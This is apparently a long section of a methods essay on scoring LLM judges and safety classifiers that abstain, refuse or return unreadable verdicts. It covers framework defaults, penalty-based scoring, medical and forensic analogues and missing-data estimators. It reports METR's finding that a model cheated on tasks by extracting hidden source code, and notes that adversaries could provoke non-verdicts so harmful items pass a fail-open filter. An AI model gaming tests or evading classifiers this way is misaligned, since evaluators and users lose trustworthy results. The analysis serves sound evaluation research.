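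Even a complete list of refusal codes misses some refusals, because a model can decline in ordinary text, such as "I can't help with that". Anthropic lists this as a separate type of refusal with no refusal code. JudgeSense would record such a reply as malformed, because the judge completed it and it contains no verdict, so its refusal rates are minimums. A rate of zero is weak evidence that an openly available model never refused if it was run without a provider's filter, since it could then refuse only in text.

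All the refusals occurred on the medical passages, which come from coronavirus research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 22 judges from other developers refused none. The prompts were identical, so a researcher who switched from Haiku to Sonnet would have lost about a quarter of these verdicts without changing the test. These passages were not a safety test, and deliberately harmful items could well produce more refusals.

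Bellibatlu and colleagues define three measures of refusal:

- The refusal rate is the share of all calls that the judge refused.
- The consistent refusal rate is the share of pairs in which it refused both wordings.
- The refusal discordance rate is the share of pairs in which it refused exactly one.

Suppose a judge sees 100 items in two wordings each and refuses 40 of the 200 calls, a refusal rate of 20%. If it refuses both wordings of 20 items, the consistent refusal rate is 20% and the discordance rate is zero. If it refuses only one wording of 40 items, the consistent refusal rate is zero and the discordance rate is 40%. Refusal depends on the item in the first case and on a change of wording that should not matter in the second. The paper's tables give only each judge's refusal rate, so they don't show which pattern Sonnet followed.

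### Why refusal is not a third label

The researchers don't treat refusal as another verdict alongside "A" and "B", because a judge that refused everything would then give matching answers on every pair and get a perfect consistency score of 1.0 without judging anything. The first version of JudgeSense had a comparable flaw. It always listed the correct passage or response first, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect.

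The rebuilt version removes a pair from the consistency score if the judge refused either wording. A pair with a malformed reply stays in and counts as a disagreement, because the judge did complete an answer. This is stricter than it needs to be, since two unreadable replies may contain the same opinion. The software also counted Sonnet's "UNCLEAR" answers to four of the factual questions as malformed, though they look more like abstentions than formatting mistakes.

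Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that removing refusals leaves each judge scored only on the items it answered, so two judges' scores may come from different items. To check how much this matters, they recalculated the results on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered in both wordings. The estimated effect of rewording changed by less than 0.01 for each judge.

That comparison is fairer, but it covers only the items that none of the three judges refused or answered unreadably. It doesn't show how Sonnet would have judged the rest. Refusals left 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs without two judgments to compare. Its consistency would range from 48.6% if the judgments in all 130 pairs had disagreed to 74.6% if they had all agreed. The researchers publish this range, but they don't use Sonnet's result on the task as evidence about wording, because refusals and malformed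 replies dominate it.

### Two safety items without a score

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a paper from Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, compares six language models on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a test of open-ended questions. The judge was a Claude model that scored replies from 1 to 10. As mentioned earlier, it refused two of the six safety items whatever the reply.

The software averaged the remaining four scores and presented the result as the safety score. The report did not indicate that the judge had never scored two of the prompts. The researchers later found the same refusal code in all eight of the project's earlier MT-Bench result files. The averages were arithmetically correct, so the team changed only how it presents them. Each report now gives the number of items averaged for each score and the number of judge refusals for each model.

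The same two items were missing for every model, so the comparison still used the same items for each, but fewer than it appeared to. The team's model averaged 9.00 on the four scored items, and a rival, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Two more scores between 1 and 10 could have put the first average anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 and the second anywhere from 6.8 to 9.8, so the order could have changed. On a separate set of 218 harmful prompts, the team's model refused 97.2% and Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6%, as checked by an automatic rule. The judge scored the quality of replies, so the two tests measure different things, but four items are too few to settle which model is safer.

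Two refused items are too few to estimate how often judges refuse in general. The team could not afford a second judge from another company, which might have scored both items. The case is still a useful warning about reporting, because no one noticed the gap through eight rounds of results.

The problem would be more serious if a judge's refusals depended on the replies. The judge would probably refuse to score the replies with the most dangerous detail, so the least safe model's worst results would be left out of its score.

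### Extracting a verdict at any cost

Some researchers avoid unreadable verdicts by adding fallbacks to the parser. *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of whether judges change their verdicts when they learn what the consequences will be, uses four steps and stops at the first that works:

1. Look for "unsafe", then "safe", on the line that should contain the verdict.
2. Look for phrases such as "not safe" or "deemed safe".
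3. Use a numeric score if there is one. A score of 2 or less means unsafe, 4 or more means safe, and 3 leaves the matter open.
4. Send the text to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and ask it to choose between safe and unsafe.

These steps produced a verdict for all 18,240 judgments, so the researchers excluded none, but the parser may have misread some replies. As the paper describes the steps, a verdict line that read "not safe" would match "safe" at the first step and never reach the second. The last step also forces a choice where the judge may not have made one. A judge that gave a score of 3 and no label was undecided, but the data would show a definite verdict from GPT-4o-mini.

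*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses a parser to read the judge's replies. If the parser can't read a reply, it searches once for one of the permitted labels, without querying the judge again. A reply that is still unreadable counts as a safety failure by the tested model.

### Defaults in evaluation frameworks

Many researchers leave these decisions to an evaluation framework, software that runs the tests and calculates the scores. One widely used framework is Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's standard scorers mark an answer incorrect if the tested model ignores the required format. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect labels the item "unscored" and leaves it out of the average, without asking the judge for another verdict.

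The Tinker Cookbook, a code library from the AI company Thinking Machines, has the opposite default. An item scores zero whenever the grader can't produce a score, whether because the judge's reply was unreadable or the grading software crashed, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError*. The table applies both rules to an example from Inspect's documentation, in a run that continues after errors.

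| Result for the item | Inspect | Tinker Cookbook |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge marks it correct | 1 | 1 |
| Judge marks it incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Grading software fails | Left out | 0 |
| Judge's verdict is unreadable | Left out | 0 |
| Reported accuracy | 50% | 25% |

Whether it is cautious to score a judge's failure as zero depends on what the test counts. The zeros make the model look less safe if a point means that it replied safely, but safer if a point means that an attack succeeded.

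Inspect records how many items were scored and unscored, so readers can check these counts for missing verdicts. Its standard reason code for refusals applies only to the tested model. Failures by the judge share the code "grader_failed", so a judge refusal normally looks the same as a malformed verdict unless the researcher adds a code. Repeated runs can also hide missing verdicts. If the judge marks an item correct in one run and gives no readable verdict in the next, Inspect by default gives the item an average of 1.0 and does not count it as unscored. The log still contains the separate results.

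With a panel of judges, a missing verdict can change which grade wins. Under the current rule in UK AISI's *Model Grading*, more than half of the whole panel must agree. If one of three judges gives no readable grade, the other two must match or the item goes unscored. An older rule, still available as an option, takes the most common grade, which means that if the two remaining judges disagree, the order in which the researcher listed them could decide the result.

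### Failing open and failing closed

A test can leave an item unscored, but a live filter has to decide whether to let it through. If the filter fails open, meaning it lets the item through, users keep getting replies when the classifier breaks, but some of those replies may be harmful. If it fails closed, as Mozilla's any-guardrail does when it can't find a label, it blocks harmless replies along with harmful ones. The product then stops working if the classifier goes down completely.

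In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the classifier returned an unknown verdict for 30 harmful outputs and 90 harmless ones.

| | Definite verdicts only | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful outputs let through (of 100) | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless outputs blocked (of 900) | 45 | 45 | 135 |

Failing open quadruples the number of harmful outputs that reach users, while failing closed triples the number of harmless outputs that are blocked. With the penalties used for Chow's rule, 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, failing open adds 300 to the total penalty and failing closed adds 90. Failing closed adds less here because a quarter of the unknown items are harmful, well above the break-even point of about 9% calculated earlier.

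The best way to handle an unknown verdict can depend on its cause. Suppose 2% of all outputs are harmful and timeouts happen at random. Among 1,000 outputs that timed out, about 20 would be harmful. With a penalty of 10 for each harmful output let through and 1 for each harmless output blocked, letting them all through would give a total penalty of 200, and blocking them all would give 980. Outputs that the judge refuses to assess are likely to include a larger share of harmful ones, so it might make sense for an operator to retry timeouts, let them through if the retry fails, and block refusals. To do this, the software must record the cause of each unknown verdict, and the operator would need to label a sample from each group to estimate how much of it is harmful.

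Evaluation software can fail open too. If a program that checks a data set for errors can't read the file, it may find none and report success. Bellibatlu and colleagues run 32 automatic checks on their benchmark and count a check as failed if it can't read its data. A false alarm does little harm, because it only delays a release until someone looks at the file.

The comparison for timeouts assumed that failures happen by chance. But if items without a verdict pass by default, an adversary has a reason to provoke non-verdicts, so harmful items could make up a much larger share of non-verdicts than they do in ordinary traffic.

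## Counting the third outcome in a score

Researchers who test a classifier can count an undecided item as a pass, a flag, or an error, or leave it out of the score. The same verdicts can produce very different scores under these four treatments. Doctors and forensic scientists have argued over the same choice for years because medical scans and firearm comparisons are often inconclusive.

### Four ways to score the same verdicts

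In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the classifier gave 825 right verdicts and 55 wrong ones. It left 30 harmful and 90 harmless outputs undecided.

| Treatment of the 120 unknowns | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 93.75% | 14.3% | 5.6% |
| Count them as passes | 91.5% | 40% | 5% |
| Count them as flags | 85.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Count them as errors | 82.5% | 40% | 15% |

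Leaving out the unknowns shows how often a definite verdict is right, which helps someone who has a verdict decide how far to trust it. The resulting score is a poor way to compare classifiers, because a classifier can raise it by abstaining on anything difficult. Leaving out the unknowns also changes the mix of items. Harmful outputs make up 10% of the full set but only 8% of the decided items.

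Counting unknowns as passes shows what would happen in a system that fails open. 40% of harmful outputs would reach users, even though accuracy would be 91.5%. Accuracy is still high because only 10% of outputs are harmful, so a program that passed everything would be 90% accurate.

Counting unknowns as flags assumes the system fails closed. The miss rate is then only 10%, but a classifier that never reached a verdict would have a miss rate of zero, so the figure means little without the false-alarm rate. It is also misleading if the real product lets undecided items through.

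Counting unknowns as errors shows how often the classifier reaches the right verdict without help. The result, 82.5%, is also the lowest accuracy the classifier could have had if forced to decide every item. The highest is 94.5%. No system with a single default for unknowns would produce both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in the last row, because it would have to pass every undecided harmful output and flag every undecided harmless one. These two rates are worst cases and would be too pessimistic as forecasts.

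The choice can also change which classifier scores higher. Suppose a second classifier returns no unknowns on the 1,000 outputs and has 20 misses and 60 false alarms, for an accuracy of 92%. The first classifier scores higher than the second if researchers leave out the unknowns, but lower under the other three treatments.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, faced a similar choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer, so some runs were neither honest successes nor ordinary failures. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the cheating runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours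 if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

### Scoring with a penalty for wrong verdicts

If an unknown verdict scores the same as a wrong one, guessing can raise a classifier's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument about chatbots that answer factual questions. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

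Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule is the same as ordinary accuracy.

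The same rule works for safety verdicts. The table below gives total scores for the 1,000 outputs when the classifier leaves its 120 unknowns undecided, when it passes them all, and when it flags them all. The last column gives the score for a program that passes all 1,000 outputs without reading them.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Unknowns left undecided | Unknowns passed | Unknowns flagged | Everything passed |
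|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 825 | 915 | 855 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 770 | 830 | 710 | 800 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 660 | 660 | 420 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 330 | 150 | −450 | 0 |

Passing the 120 unknowns adds 90 right verdicts and 30 wrong ones. The gain and loss are equal when the penalty for each wrong verdict is 3, which corresponds to t = 0.75. Abstaining therefore scores higher than passing only when t exceeds 0.75, which is the share of the unknowns that are harmless and so the chance that passing one is right. Flagging an unknown is right only a quarter of the time, so it scores higher than abstaining only when t is below 0.25.

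These break-even points treat the 120 unknowns as a single group. If the classifier's confidence varies among them, it could do better by passing the outputs most likely to be harmless and abstaining on the rest.

The penalty can also be written as a reward for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of Kalai and colleagues' work, scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, according to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). These scores are the old ones multiplied by 1 − t, with t added, so they rank classifiers in the same order. At t = 0.75, the 825 right verdicts and 120 abstentions score 825 + 120 × 0.75 = 915, the same as the 915 right verdicts from passing the unknowns.

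### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A researcher who uses a general-purpose model as a judge could write the penalty into its instructions and let it decide when to abstain. Experiments with factual questions suggest that this is unreliable. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstained.

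Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with the answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, the value of t had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

The models did little better when Moon removed the need to estimate confidence. He showed each model a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037.

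These are small models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method that it describes as the first to make one model follow any confidence target the user states. For a judge without such training, it is safer to collect a confidence score and apply the threshold outside the model, as in the methods described earlier. This guarantees that coverage never rises as t rises, but the threshold still needs to be calibrated on similar material. When Moon calibrated a threshold on trivia questions and used it on another set of questions, it scored lower at t = 0.75 than offering the model the words "I abstain".

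### Different penalties for misses and false alarms

Using a single t penalises misses and false alarms equally. In the table of scores, this favours the program that passes everything. That program catches nothing, yet it beats the abstaining classifier at t = 0.5.

The remedy is to penalize a miss by M and a false alarm by F, which gives each verdict its own confidence threshold. To maximize its expected score, a classifier should pass an item only if the probability that the item is harmless exceeds M/(1 + M), and flag it only if the probability that it is harmful exceeds F/(1 + F).

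This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right verdict, an unknown loses 1 point, a false alarm loses 1 + F and a miss loses 1 + M. The earlier losses were 0.2 for a review, 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, a ratio of 1 to 5 to 50. Matching that ratio gives F = 4 and M = 49, so the classifier needs 98% confidence to pass an item and 80% to flag it.

| Handling | Right | Misses | False alarms | Score |
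|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unknowns left undecided | 825 | 10 | 45 | 155 |
| Unknowns flagged | 855 | 10 | 135 | −175 |
| Unknowns passed | 915 | 40 | 45 | −1,225 |
| Everything passed | 900 | 100 | 0 | −4,000 |

Accuracy would put these in almost the reverse order. With no penalties, passing the unknowns comes first and leaving them undecided comes last.

Scoring an unknown as zero assumes that the item does no harm while it is undecided, which is reasonable if a reviewer sees it before any user does. If the product fails open, the 30 undecided harmful outputs reach users and should count as misses, so the true score is −1,225 even if the classifier logged them as unknown. Researchers therefore need to know, or assume, what the product will do with unknowns before choosing a score for them.

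Researchers also have to choose the penalties. Kalai and colleagues accept that ideal penalties would reflect the likely harm from each mistake, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. They prefer a somewhat arbitrary stated threshold to an unstated one. For a safety classifier, researchers can let readers calculate a score with penalties that fit their own product by publishing the six counts in the original table: flags, passes and unknowns for harmful and harmless items.

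### Inconclusive results in medicine

Studies of medical tests usually compare each result with that of a more trusted test, called the reference standard. The classic summary is a 2-by-2 table of positive and negative results for patients with and without the disease. The table has no cell for a scan that nobody can read.

Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, propose adding a third row for such results. The table of 1,000 outputs has the same form, with rows and columns swapped. The paper applies the idea to CT angiography, a scan that shows whether the arteries of the heart have narrowed. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, covering 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to build the table both with and without the third row.

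With the unreadable scans excluded, the pooled sensitivity, or recall, was 98.2%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test detects. Schuetz and colleagues then used an "intention-to-diagnose" approach, which counts each unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient had the disease and a false positive if not. Sensitivity fell to 92.7%. The change in scoring alone roughly quadrupled the share of patients counted as missed, from 1.8% to 7.3%.

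*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) rescored the same 26 studies under all four treatments. Specificity, in the last column, is the share of patients without the disease who test negative. The paper's statistical model differs slightly from the original, so its figures do too.

| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
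|---|---:|---:|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues disagree with the advice to count unreadable scans as wrong. If, among patients with the same true condition, a scan is equally likely to fail whether its answer would have been right or wrong, the readable scans are a fair sample of each group. Excluding the unreadable scans then does not bias sensitivity or specificity, while counting them as wrong makes the test look worse than it is. In simulations where one in ten results was missing at random, counting the missing results as wrong put both measures about 12% too low.

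Even under that assumption, excluding failed scans can distort other measures. If scans fail more often for one group than the other, excluding them changes the apparent prevalence of the disease and therefore the chance that a positive result is right.

The disagreement depends on why the result is missing. For a classifier, the assumption is plausible when a network fault interrupts a request, but not when the classifier abstains, because it withholds its least confident verdicts, which are more likely to be wrong. If the 120 unknowns in the example were random failures, 14.3% would be a fair estimate of how often the classifier misses harmful outputs when it decides, but it is probably too low if they were abstentions.

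Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, divide inconclusive results into invalid and valid ones. A result is invalid if the test did not work, for example because the urine sample was contaminated. It is valid if the test worked but the result fell between positive and negative, and repeating the test should then give much the same result. They keep the third row of the table for valid inconclusive results and list the invalid ones separately, with their causes.

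Among unknown verdicts, timeouts and malformed replies resemble invalid results, while abstentions and middle labels resemble valid ones. Judge refusals are harder to classify because they usually recur on a second attempt, as valid results do, but the judge has not assessed the item.

Shinkins and colleagues show how the treatment of inconclusive results changes the scores of a CT scan for bladder cancer, for which 15% of results were valid but inconclusive. When they left these out, specificity was 100% and 99% of positive results were right. Counting them as positive lowered those figures to 83% and 58%. They prefer to count them as positive when the scan would replace the first examination of the bladder, because patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a further examination. The score then matches what happens to the patient. For the same reason, counting unknowns as flags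 suits a filter that fails closed.

They also describe a measure called effectiveness, the number of correct results divided by all results, including inconclusive ones. It was 84% for this scan, compared with 99% when inconclusive results were left out. In the example of 1,000 outputs, effectiveness is the 82.5% in the last row. They worry that if this measure is added, readers may ignore it and look only at the familiar ones, which still exclude inconclusive results.

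Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies had adequately reported whether there were any inconclusive results. Ten years later, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) reviewed methods for handling such results in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* and found that researchers were not regularly using these methods. They also warn that excluding in-between results leaves mostly patients who are clearly ill or clearly healthy, on whom almost any test does well. A safety benchmark that excluded the items on which classifiers abstain would have the same flaw.

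### Inconclusive results in firearm examination

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. In the procedure that *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes, an examiner first checks that an item has enough marks to compare. The examiner then chooses identification (the same gun), elimination (different guns) or one of three grades of inconclusive. In a test of examiners, the researchers know which gun fired each item, so "inconclusive" is never the true answer.

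Published error rates for forensic firearms examiners are low. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons. The estimated rate of false positives (wrong identifications) was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. The estimated rate of false negatives (wrong eliminations) was 2.87% for bullets and 1.87% for cartridge cases. None of these rates measures how often the examiners reached no conclusion.

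An error rate can change greatly depending on how inconclusive results are counted. Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs of cartridge cases, each pair fired from two different guns, and reports 39 correct eliminations, one false identification and 60 inconclusive results. The error rate is 1% if inconclusive results count as acceptable answers, 2.5% if they are left out, and 61% if they count as errors.

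*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* provides real figures for two pistol models, a Beretta and a HiPoint. The table gives the error rate for the Beretta minus the rate for the HiPoint, in percentage points.

| Pairs compared | Only wrong conclusions count as errors | Inconclusive results also count as errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fired by the same gun | +0.2 | +11.9 |
| Fired by different guns | −0.7 | +6.5 |

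Examiners did about equally well with both pistols if only wrong conclusions count as errors. If inconclusive results also count, they did much worse with the Beretta on pairs from the same gun, almost entirely because inconclusive results were 11.7 points more common. The differences for pairs from different guns were not statistically significant.

The argument for counting an inconclusive result as an error is that the marks may have been clear enough for the examiner to reach a conclusion. In that case, the examiner failed to do the job, and the failure can leave an innocent suspect under suspicion when the suspect's gun should have been eliminated. If inconclusive results never count against examiners, they can also keep their error rate low by reporting "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is hard. A jury that hears of a 1% error rate may then assume that the examiner gives the right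 answer 99% of the time.

The argument against counting "inconclusive" as an error is that some pairs do not contain enough information for anyone to decide. Penalizing an honest "inconclusive" would push examiners to guess, the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticize in tests of chatbots. A guess in a criminal case could help convict the wrong person.

*Blind testing in firearms*, from a laboratory that mixes test items into its examiners' work, accepts part of each argument. It says that an inconclusive result may indicate an error in the process if the evidence should have allowed an answer, and that someone should investigate. It also says that "inconclusive" must remain an available result, and compares it to the detection limit in toxicology, the level below which a laboratory cannot reliably measure a substance. The laboratory's examiners must record why they reached no conclusion.

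Examining the undecided items seems the better approach for safety classifiers too. Researchers have to do this to tell an item that nobody could settle from an easy one that the classifier failed to decide, because excusing or penalizing every undecided item treats the two alike.

### When an abstention is a mistake

An abstention can be the right choice even when the withheld verdict would have been correct. Suppose a test sets t at 0.75, so that each wrong verdict loses 3 points, and a calibrated classifier gives each of 100 outputs a 60% chance of being harmless. Passing them all would be right 60 times, but the score would be 60 − 40 × 3 = −60. Abstaining on all of them scores zero, so it is the better choice for each output, including the 60 that turn out to be harmless.

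An abstention is unjustified under the test's rule if the classifier's confidence was above the threshold. Researchers often can't observe a model's confidence directly, but Moon uses a check that doesn't require them to. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline that question at a higher one, provided that its beliefs stay the same. One of the models violated this requirement on up to 40% of questions. Such violations can't occur when an external threshold is applied to a fixed confidence score.

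A classifier can also follow the rule but abstain on the wrong items if its confidence is a poor guide to its errors. Moon compared the questions each model declined with the same number chosen by two other methods. Per 100 abstentions, the models withheld about seven more correct answers than if the questions had been chosen using the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, but about six fewer than if they had been chosen by asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer. Some of these results changed with a different grader, so they are weak evidence that models choose their abstentions badly.

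Both checks take the classifier's abilities as given. A third standard is whether a competent person could have decided the item from the same text, under the same policy. By this standard, an unknown verdict is unjustified for plain bomb-making instructions but justified for a coded message that might concern a drug deal, if careful readers can't interpret it either.

The standards can conflict. A small guard trained only on English may be right to abstain on a threat in Greek, because its guess would be close to random, but the product still has no verdict on a message that any Greek speaker would flag. Researchers who want to improve the confidence score should use the first kind of standard, and those who want to know whether the guard is good enough for the job should use the last.

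Fine-tuning language models on examples of abstention can also make them decline more questions that they should answer, according to studies cited by Wen and colleagues. A test that gives credit for every unknown verdict would not detect this.

### Items whose true label is disputed

All of these scores need a correct answer for each item. Medical researchers have an established way to record cases without one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends extending the 3-by-2 table to 3-by-3 if the reference test can also be indeterminate. This hardly mattered in the studies of heart scans, where only 0.1% of reference results were non-evaluable, but people disagree far more often about whether text is harmful.

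Suppose people dispute the labels of 60 of the 1,000 outputs, of which 20 were labelled harmful and 40 harmless. The classifier's verdicts are unchanged.

| Reference label | Flagged | Passed | Unknown | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreed harmful | 55 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Agreed harmless | 35 | 755 | 70 | 860 |
| Disputed | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 105 | 775 | 120 | 1,000 |

The extra row shows that the classifier abstained on half of the disputed outputs but on fewer than 10% of the others, so its abstentions partly track human disagreement. However, 90 of the 120 unknowns were on outputs whose labels people agree on, and those are the ones to check for unjustified abstention.

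Many benchmark builders drop disputed items. Half of the classifier's misses here were on disputed outputs, so dropping those outputs would make the test easier and lower the miss rate from 10% to 6.25% without making the classifier any safer.

Taking the majority label keeps disputed items but hides the disagreement. If six of ten annotators call an output harmful, a classifier that flags it gets a full point and one that abstains gets none, as if all ten had agreed.

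A scoring rule can instead use the annotators' votes by averaging a verdict's score over all their labels. If a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and q is the share of annotators who call the item harmful, then a flag scores q − 3(1 − q) and a pass scores (1 − q) − 3q.

| Annotators who say "harmful" | Flag | Pass | Unknown |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.6 | −2.6 | 0 |
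| 6 of 10 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | −2.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under this method, "unknown" is the best verdict when between 25% and 75% of annotators call the item harmful, and a verdict that every annotator rejects gets the worst possible score. With only three annotators, one unusual opinion changes the share who call the item harmful by about 33 percentage points, so the method needs larger panels than most benchmarks use.

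The rule also needs a separate set of votes for each policy, as in the test of middle labels proposed earlier. If strict and permissive votes were mixed, the rule could reward a classifier for abstaining on an item that has a clear label under either policy.

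## Errors hidden behind abstentions

The scoring rules so far give every unknown verdict the same value. However, in most abstentions the classifier withheld a verdict, and nobody has checked whether it was right.

### How answering less improves a score

In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) ran one image classifier with two confidence thresholds. The underlying predictions were identical, but the stricter threshold lowered coverage by 20 percentage points and raised the average score on the answered images by 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

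The same thing can happen with the 1,000 chatbot outputs if the operator tightens the threshold and withholds another 200 verdicts, 30 of them wrong.

| | 120 unknowns | 320 unknowns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong definite verdicts | 55 of 880 | 25 of 680 |
| Selective risk | 6.25% | 3.7% |
| Lowest possible error rate without abstention | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Highest possible error rate without abstention | 17.5% | 34.5% |

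The lowest possible error rate assumes that every withheld verdict would have been right, and the highest assumes that every one would have been wrong. The gap between them equals the share of items left undecided. Tightening the threshold lowers selective risk but widens this gap, so the reader knows less about the classifier's overall error rate.

An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that the 120 withheld verdicts were no more accurate than the published ones and no less accurate than a coin toss. The error rate would then be between 6.25% and 11.5%. Neither assumption is safe. For example, some classifiers do worse than a coin toss on certain kinds of input.

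When few verdicts are missing, the range may be narrow enough without any assumptions. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, each judge was supposed to give 8,400 scores, and one Qwen judge failed to give 54 of them (0.6%). But the missing scores were spread unevenly, with 25 on the instruction-following criterion, 19 of them for replies from a Qwen model. A comparison of models on that criterion is therefore less reliable than one would expect from the 0.6%.

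Other judges abstain far more often. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges that assess images and text together, using items altered to expose their biases. When the prompt allowed "N/A" as an answer, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL gave it for nearly half of the items of one altered type. The benchmark excludes items answered "N/A" from the scores but publishes the abstention rate separately, so readers can see that the scores for that type cover only about half of its items.

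### Abstentions as missing data

Choe and colleagues treat a withheld verdict as a missing value. They want to estimate the counterfactual score, the score the classifier would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain.

Let S be the score of the classifier's verdict on an item, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. S is defined even when the classifier withholds its verdict by abstaining. The counterfactual score, ψ, is the average of S over all items, whereas selective accuracy is the average over answered items only.

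The counterfactual score matters when someone may later rely on the hidden verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, a company offers a free image classifier that abstains on some images and a paid version that answers them all. A customer wants to know how good the paid version is before buying it. In another example, a hospital sends difficult scans to a radiologist but occasionally has to use the software's answer.

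Recovering the score requires two conditions. The first is that scores are "missing at random", which means that for a given item, whether the classifier abstains is unrelated to whether its verdict would be right. Despite the name, the classifier can abstain much more often on some items than on others, as long as the content of the items accounts for the difference. Choe and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever the test items are independent of the classifier's training data, because the classifier then abstains without access to the correct label. The condition can fail if the test items were in the training data, which is a real risk with public safety benchmarks.

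The second condition is positivity, which means the classifier must have a minimum chance of giving a definite verdict on every item. If π(x) is the probability that it abstains on item x, then 1 − π(x) must never fall below some positive number ε.

If both conditions hold, the answered items of each kind are a fair sample of all items of that kind, so an evaluator can use them to estimate how the classifier would do on the unanswered ones.

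### The doubly robust estimator

In an invented example, the judge reviews 1,000 outputs in two languages. Within each language, its abstentions are unrelated to whether it would have been right.

| Language | Outputs | Answered | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 600 | 540 | 513 |
| Greek | 400 | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 583 |

Selective accuracy is 583 out of 640, or 91.1%. But the judge was right on 95% of the English outputs it answered and 70% of the Greek ones, and 40% of all outputs are Greek. Its counterfactual accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

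Real items rarely fall into two neat groups, so the evaluator fits two statistical models. One predicts the judge's score on an item from the item's content, using the answered items. The other predicts the chance that the judge abstains. The estimator combines them:

ψ̂ = (1/n) × the sum over all items of [ μ̂(x) + (1 − R)/(1 − π̂(x)) × (S − μ̂(x)) ]

Here μ̂(x) is the predicted score, π̂(x) is the predicted chance of abstention, and R is 1 if the judge abstained and 0 if it answered. The first term is the item's predicted score. The second term is zero for unanswered items. For answered items, it measures the prediction error, with more weight on the kinds of items the judge seldom answers. The judge answered only a quarter of the Greek outputs, so each answered one has a weight of 4.

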